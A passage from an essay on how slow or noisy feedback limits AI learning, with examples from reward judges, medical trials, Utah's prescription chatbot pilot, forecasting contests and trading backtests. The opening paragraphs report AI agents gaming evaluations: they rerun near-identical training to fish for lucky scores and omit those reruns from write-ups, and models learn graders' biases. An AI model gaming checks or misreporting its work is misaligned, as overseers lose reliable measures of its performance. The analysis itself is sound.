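A rubric can teach a model what experts can already recognise. Beyond that, Silver and Sutton's objection to judging in advance applies, because a brilliant but unusual argument may earn no points. Machine checks have a similar limit. Keles, a writer on software verification, notes that they cover only the facts a person chose to test.

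Random mistakes by a judge matter less than consistent ones. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time, with errors at random. An improvement in the model then changes the average reward by only 60% as much as it would with a perfect judge, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many attempts when the model succeeds about half the time. Developers can run those extra attempts. But if the judge always favours long answers, the model learns to write long answers, and more training makes this worse.

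Fast checking also makes a model more likely to find flaws in its grader. If one attempt in 10,000 fools the grader, a person who inspects 100 attempts will probably miss it. A million attempts will include about 100 that fool it, and training will reinforce them all.

Agents also exploit noise deliberately. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high. In the Epoch AI test, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI admits in its documentation that Sol sometimes cheats.

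Hidden tests are a partial remedy. In a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, agents see a validation score after each submission but never their score on the hidden test data, where some of their gains disappear. Hidden tests work when the developer has more data of the right kind. A developer who wants to know whether a rubric for legal complaints predicts success in court still has to wait for court rulings.

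### Does the skill spread?

Slow feedback would matter less if training on checkable problems also made models good at other work. One reason to doubt that it does is that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but gained almost nothing in Epoch AI's research test.

Progress on freelance work is more encouraging. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, according to Human Progress, which republished the findings. The rate has since risen rapidly, and Fable 5 set a new record. Some of the improvement may be transfer from mathematics and code, but developers may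 also have trained their models directly on this kind of work. Although the projects are hard for a program to grade, human evaluators can judge a finished design as soon as they see it, so the index doesn't show how well AI does at work whose results take years to appear.

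## Why is it slow to learn whether medical AI helps patients?

Medical AI is useful only if patients end up healthier. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but a treatment decision takes longer to check because illness takes time to run its course and hospital records do not show how a patient would have fared with different care.

### What hospital records leave out

Sometimes the only problem is that mistakes take a long time to come to light. If a program misses a small tumour on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), nobody may know until the woman finds a lump a year or two later.

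Collecting data for longer does not remove confounding, in which several causes are mixed together and it is unclear whether an action produced an outcome. For many years, researchers who followed large groups of women found less heart disease among those who took hormones after the menopause. But these women also tended to be healthier and wealthier already. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002 its researchers reported about 29% more heart disease in the hormone group. An AI trained on the earlier data would probably have recommended hormones to protect the heart.

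Treatment can also change the outcome a model is meant to predict. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

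Finally, records often contain an outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat, a problem known as selective labels. For example, researchers often identify sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, by searching records for patients with failing organs whose doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, that patient is counted as free of it. A model that correctly flagged the patient would then look wrong, even though such cases are where it could help most.

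### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes patient-record software for many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (McNemar, *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*). Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

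Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It used billing codes, which University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes as too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had acted.

Another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Jenna Wiens, who helped to lead the study, suspected that the model's inputs encoded the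 doctors' suspicions.

Epic replied that hospitals using the model had seen 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A small randomised trial, described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, supports the claim about speed. At one hospital in late 2019, staff saw the model's alerts for 285 emergency patients but not for 313 others. A poor predictor may still help if its alerts make staff act faster on suspicions they already have. But a trial of 598 patients is far too small to measure a modest effect on deaths.

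In 2022 Epic released a second version. It uses a different kind of model, trains on each hospital's own past patients and adopts a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic also reduced its reliance on antibiotic orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

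| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but 74% to 87% of flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood-count result, because Epic considers the model unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

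Doctors were already seeing the new alerts during the test. The researchers identified sepsis from cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order these could be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

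Nearly eight years after the first release, nobody had shown in a large trial that either version reduces deaths. In August 2025 more than 100 health organisations were still using the original. Any large hospital could have run the 2021 test within months, on records it already had, before it switched the alerts on, so the wait for patient outcomes explains little of the delay. The case mostly shows what happens when hospitals skip an available check, although it is often cited as proof that some failures appear only in use.

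### How large a trial has to be

Random assignment removes confounding, because chance alone decides which patients get the treatment. The size of the trial follows from the same rule as for comparing two versions of an AI system. If a share p₁ of patients die with ordinary care and p₂ with the AI, a trial with 80% power needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, the term in square brackets is 0.172 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives about 13,500 per group.

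| Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |

As with self-driving cars, a large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. Most new treatments bring small ones.

MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital in the 2026 sepsis study, recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year, and 9% of those patients died in hospital. At that rate, it would need about 15 years to enrol the 27,000 patients statistically required for the middle row, but twenty such hospitals could do it in nine months.

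### When an early measurement can replace the outcome

Researchers can often shorten a trial by using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. This worked well for HIV because the amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether a drug is working, and patients whose levels stay low live far longer.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed two drugs that suppressed the extra beats, encainide and flecainide, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats had already declined on one of the drugs to either continue that drug or take a placebo. After ten months on average, more patients had died on the drugs (63 of 755) than on the placebo (26 of 743).

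The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs could also trigger more dangerous rhythms, which counting extra beats did not capture. A surrogate is trustworthy only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. Researchers usually learn whether it does from earlier trials that measured both. An AI rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have had plentiful, fast feedback and learned to prescribe these drugs even though they increased deaths.

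### AI in breast screening

The largest randomised test of medical AI so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

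The main outcome was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include the tumours that screening missed, so counting them fills in many of the missing labels. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was just below that, at 18%.

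Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the trial's result as fewer missed cancers, 82 with AI compared with 93 without it, but chance could easily explain that difference. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to show reliably that AI reduces interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by 12%. There is better evidence that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, apparently without causing more cancers to be missed.

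Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, and its sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI. That works out to about 76 extra cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have appeared at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Telling these cases apart takes longer follow-up, and even interval cancers are only an indirect measure of the effect on deaths.

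The trial took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. It could enrol so many women within 20 months because Sweden already invites women for regular mammograms.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

A trial in Kenya was much shorter. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had built AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of the tool, found that clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

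*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinicians access to the tool and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and they telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. Doctors who did not know which group each patient was in judged whether the treatment had failed. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

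Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though it did not rule out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5%, with the same allowance for patients who share a clinician, would have taken about 16,000 patients per group, more than three times as many as they had.

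Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 31 among the patients the researchers analysed. Detecting a modest change in these outcomes would have required more than 100,000 patients, so the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in clinicians' notes as better in the AI group. Better notes are weak evidence of better health, for the reason CAST made clear. Clinicians also often didn't fully follow the AI's advice, which is a simpler explanation for the missing benefit. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, reviewers considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully only 20% of the time. The trial measured the tool's effect when used by these clinicians, and a better model might make little difference if they still ignored its advice.

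The model was GPT-4o, and more capable models were available by the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one moment in time. If every new model needed its own trial, medical evidence would always be about an old one. It is more workable to treat a good result as evidence for later versions that pass the same checks on notes and advice, while continuing to count failures among patients.

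### Drugs that AI designs

AI has made finding drug candidates faster, but they still have to be tested in patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it discovered with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before approval. In Insilico's announcement, the lead investigator estimates that approval will take three to four years if things go well.

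An earlier trial used a surrogate measure, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Regulators have approved other drugs for this disease on the same measure. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the 18 patients on the highest dose, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. With so few patients, the true average change on that dose could plausibly have been from 11 to 186 millilitres.

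Insilico says it took about 18 months to choose a biological target and design the drug, which it announced in early 2021. If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, testing will have taken about nine years. An AI that designed the drug in a day would have shortened the whole process by only about 15%. AI could help more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Doubling the success rate would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials, though testing each one would still take as long.

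### Utah's prescription renewals

A government can also let an AI work before anyone has proved that it helps patients, and remove human checks in stages. In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. The chatbot may not start or change treatments, or renew controlled drugs.

In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The second phase starts only if the first shows consistent safety, and in it a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the AI can act alone. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and the state can end the pilot at any time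 under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, the disagreements generally involved mild risks, and the state removed one drug from the list.

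These results are weak evidence about rare harm. In a similar Utah pilot run by another company, Legion, doctors have to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Even if none of those 1,250 renewals caused serious harm, the rule of three would show only that such harm follows fewer than about one in 400 renewals. The 98% standard may also be stricter than human doctors could meet, if Doctronic's reviewers agree with one another only about 91% of the time.

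Agreement between doctors and the AI is also only a surrogate for patient benefit. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme, partly because patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctors and the AI could agree on every one of those renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

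Doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026). By October, before any long-term results from Doctronic were available, Utah had approved three more health AI pilots (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Introducing the service in stages limits the damage from early mistakes, but measuring whether patients benefit also requires a comparison group, which a state could create by offering the service to some applicants later than others.

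### Can existing records and simulated patients shorten the wait?

Hospitals hold records of millions of treatments. In trial emulation, researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join, when treatment starts and what counts as an outcome. They then find patients in the records who fit each group and adjust for differences between the groups. This can take months instead of years.

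Shirley Wang and colleagues (2023) tested trial emulation by using insurance records to imitate 32 completed trials. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the real trials. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the others. Trial emulation is therefore a good way to study established drugs with well-recorded outcomes. It cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks frail, and it cannot evaluate a new drug or AI tool that no patient has used.

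Ordinary records are more powerful when combined with random assignment. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid treatments, recruited patients in hospitals across the country, needed very little extra data from staff and followed patients through national records. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020. By mid-June its researchers had announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%, in a comparison of more than 6,400 patients. Hospitals could test sepsis alerts in much the same way, because deaths from sepsis also come quickly. But this method could not have shortened the two years of follow-up behind MASAI's results.

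Simulated patients can make a trial smaller. If a model predicts how each participant would have fared without treatment, researchers can subtract some of the natural variation between people. The more closely the predictions correlate with actual results, the fewer patients the trial needs. For an outcome such as lung capacity, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of patients by a quarter, but researchers would still have to follow each patient for just as long.

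Simulated patients have been useful in a narrow case. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for automatic insulin control, although human trials still followed. Blood sugar responds to insulin within hours, and researchers can check simulated responses against frequent measurements from real people. Researchers understand sepsis much less well, so a simulated sepsis patient would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions about how the disease responds to treatment.

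## Can AI learn from the results of policies and investments?

A medical trial can compare thousands of patients with the same illness, but a government usually has only one economy. If it cuts a tax and growth speeds up, it can't go back and keep the tax to see what would have happened.

Governments can try some policies in several places at once. Suppose half of the 50 American states, chosen by lot, adopt a policy. Rearranging the formula for comparing two versions of an AI system gives the smallest effect that n states in each group would usually reveal:

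δ = 4σ/√n

With 25 states in each group, the smallest detectable effect, δ, is 0.8σ. If changes in unemployment normally differ between states by a standard deviation of one percentage point, a policy has to move unemployment by 0.8 points to be detected, which few policies do. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take 1,600 states in each group. States also choose their own policies, which adds confounding.

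Experiments on families or individuals can be much larger, but the results may take decades. In the 1990s, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled about 4,600 families in poor neighbourhoods and randomly offered some of them housing vouchers. Early studies found little effect on the parents' earnings. In 2016, Chetty, Hendren and Katz reported that children who were under 13 when their families used the vouchers to move earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties. An AI that judged the vouchers by the parents' earnings would have concluded that they did not raise incomes.

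People also adapt to a policy. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials learned the formula, an implausible number of households scored just below the cut-off. Adaptation can make small experiments misleading too. Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young people find work, varying the share of job seekers who got help in each area. Participants did better, but partly at the expense of others who wanted the same jobs. A trial that helped only a few people in each town would have missed most of that harm.

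### How predictable are people's lives?

As with simulated patients, good predictions of how people would fare without a policy would let governments run smaller experiments. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, covering the first nine years of a child born around 2000. They revealed six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction, for half of the families, and 160 teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

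The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of guessing the average)

so 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%, and 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

Complex models gained very little over a simple regression that used the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome. The regression beat many of the entries and did only slightly worse than the best one. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Using the predictions would reduce the number of participants an experiment needs by only about a fifth for grades and a twentieth for evictions.

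A few thousand families are a small dataset for machine learning, and the organisers removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. Later work suggests that more data helps with some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model on Danish registers of health, work and income, which cover about six million people. It predicted deaths among people aged 35 to 65 better than simpler methods did. But illness often appears in the records before a death, which may make death easier to predict than a layoff. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

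### Can AI forecast world events better than people?

Narayanan co-wrote the Fragile Families study with many other researchers. He and Kapoor made a similar argument about world events in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the forecasting error is due to chance and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human flaws, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

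Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared teams of professional forecasters and AI bots on the same questions since 2024. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026) gives the results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
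| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

A second test, ForecastBench, scores forecasts by (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and found that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, clearly beat the best language model. A year later, superforecasters still led, scoring 0.081 to the best model's 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters,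 according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to judge newer systems. The superforecasters' score on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams do better. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest, but the objections are sound. The Metaculus results are better evidence because the professionals made new forecasts each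 season.

AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such cups are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's great advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

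Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, because AI has matched human forecasters without clearly beating them. The bots should level off about here if people are already near the limit of accuracy, but further improvement at the recent pace would soon refute the prediction. Confirming a lead may still take a while. Judging by the variation in the spring results, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points, and it had 99 that season. Those questions also covered business, sport and technology, so they provide weaker evidence about geopolitics alone.

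### Questions that take years

The spring questions all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench also includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its three-year forecasts from 2024 will not resolve until 2027, and its ten-year forecasts from that year will not resolve until 2034. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years.

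Old human forecasts give some idea of how hard long-range prediction is. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) tested language models that combined economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. The models beat a simple average one year ahead, most clearly for growth, but much of the advantage disappeared at two years. The economists' own two-year forecasts were poor, so they gave the models little useful information to combine.

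Governments also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each available policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead because of confounding. For example, if a party tends to win when the economy is already weak, its victory may predict a weak economy without causing one. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Researchers can use the game to test whether AI can tell causes from correlations, but not to learn how a real economy would respond.

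### Simulated populations

Researchers have also tried replacing the people in an experiment with language models. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer as a varied sample of Americans would in 70 survey experiments, which had involved about 105,000 real participants. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about. However, GPT-4 exaggerated the effects and did less well on a separate set of very large studies that each compared many treatments.

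Simulating particular people is harder. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues based each simulated person on a two-hour interview. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2025), the answers of simulated individuals had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. A model can evidently predict an average response well even when it is poor at predicting who will respond.

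Most of these experiments measured what people said soon after reading something. The method is therefore useful for narrowing ten versions of a tax reminder to the best two, which can then be tested on real taxpayers. The effects of a housing subsidy are much harder to simulate, because simulated landlords would have to raise rents as real ones would over several years. Few real experiments of that kind exist to check the simulation against, for the same reasons that governments wanted a simulation.

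### How long does it take to tell skill from luck?

Investors see prices change every second, but most of each change is noise. The usual measure of an investment strategy is its Sharpe ratio, S = μ/σ, where μ is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment and σ is the standard deviation of those yearly returns. After T years, chance makes the measured average uncertain by about σ/√T. Dividing μ by this uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

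t = S × √T

By the usual standard, t has to reach 1.96 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, so T = (1.96/S)². An investor whose expected t is exactly 1.96 still falls short half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about twice as long:

| Sharpe ratio | Years until expected t is 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Frequent trading can shorten the wait. If trades are independent and each earns m on average with a standard deviation of s, then after N trades

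t = (m/s) × √N

If a strategy has a small advantage, with an average return per trade of 0.05 standard deviations (m/s = 0.05), t reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 1,540 trades. That takes about six years at one trade per working day, but about a week at 300 a day. However, the trades have to be independent. Buying 300 technology stocks on the same morning is close to making a single bet, because their prices tend to move together. Checking the price of one investment every minute adds almost no evidence about its average return, which depends only on the first and last prices. Each trade also has a cost, which can easily exceed a small advantage. Results can also mislead when large losses are rare. A strategy that insures others against a crash earns a little almost every day, so it will look skilful until a crash happens.

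### Tests on past prices

An investor can avoid waiting for results by testing a strategy on old prices, which takes seconds, but this risks overfitting, or finding patterns in noise. If someone tests 1,000 independent but worthless strategies on ten years of prices, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 by luck alone. With a million strategies, it will be about 1.5. An AI that can invent and test strategies continuously therefore needs to meet a stricter standard than a person who tests five.

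Wiecki and colleagues (2016) compared how 888 strategies on Quantopian, a platform for amateur investors, performed in tests on past prices with how they performed afterwards. The strategies' Sharpe ratios in the tests explained less than 2.5% of the variation in their later performance. Even real patterns tend to weaken once other investors trade on them.

A further problem is that language models may have read about the period they are tested on. A model asked to pick stocks as of January 2020 may already know about the pandemic. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that models could recall exact market figures from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge did not solve this. Hiding names and dates also failed, because the models could often work them out from context.

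A clean test must use events from after the model's training data ends, and for a new model that period may be only a few months. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, demonstrating skill takes about four years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

### Live trials of AI investors

AI can now match expert economic forecasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested language models on forecasting economic indicators before the figures were released. The best came so close to the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg that the difference could be due to chance. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which AI forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep it from knowing the results. The AI did as well as the market, partly by relying on market prices. Neither result implies that an investor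 could profit from the forecasts, because that requires information that prices do not already reflect.

Some AI forecasts are more accurate than market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several models beat prediction markets well before an event, but the markets responded faster to breaking news and were more accurate closer to the event. A trader might profit from the models' early advantage if the gains exceeded trading costs.

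In Alpha Arena, a public contest in autumn 2025, six leading models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between 30% and 63%. A strategy would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach statistical significance (t = 1.96) in 17 days, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model invests best. The large losses show that several models took big risks.

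The boldest claims come from company founders. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If prices on Kalshi were fair, no strategy could have had more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. That would be strong evidence of skill if the trader had been picked in advance, but Kalshi has many customers, and the rare winners are the ones who tell their stories. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. If that is a yearly figure and the portfolio's standard deviation is also 25%, it would take about four years to rule out luck, or about one year if the standard deviation is half as large. Alexander believes both founders but allows that the stock-market gains could be luck.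 Audited accounts of every strategy the companies tried, including those they abandoned, would make the claims much easier to judge.

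## When does past experience stop being useful?

A trading strategy that worked on old prices often stops working once other investors discover it. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned from and those it now faces. Hospital models, fraud detectors and self-driving cars have similar problems. Data from more patients or more miles of driving improves a system only while the old cases still resemble the new ones.

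### What can change

If x stands for what a system observes and y for the outcome it has to predict, its cases follow the joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

where p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input.

Sometimes only a model's inputs change. In February 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began applying its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports that before the change, staff needed to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. Afterward, they needed to screen 136. Among the kinds of patients the model had originally covered, the number was only 22, so what the model had learned about them remained true.

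The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. When a better treatment arrives, patients with the same test results are less likely to die, so a model trained on old records will overestimate their risk.

Finally, people may change their behaviour because of the system, as Colombian officials did once they knew the formula for the poverty score. This can alter both p(x) and p(y|x).

The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the inputs have shifted, developers can often reuse old cases and give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. If the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, they need new outcomes. If people are reacting to the system, every new version may cause another change.

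### When a prediction changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise when the model is in use, the bank wants to minimise

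PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases stay the same whichever model the bank chooses.

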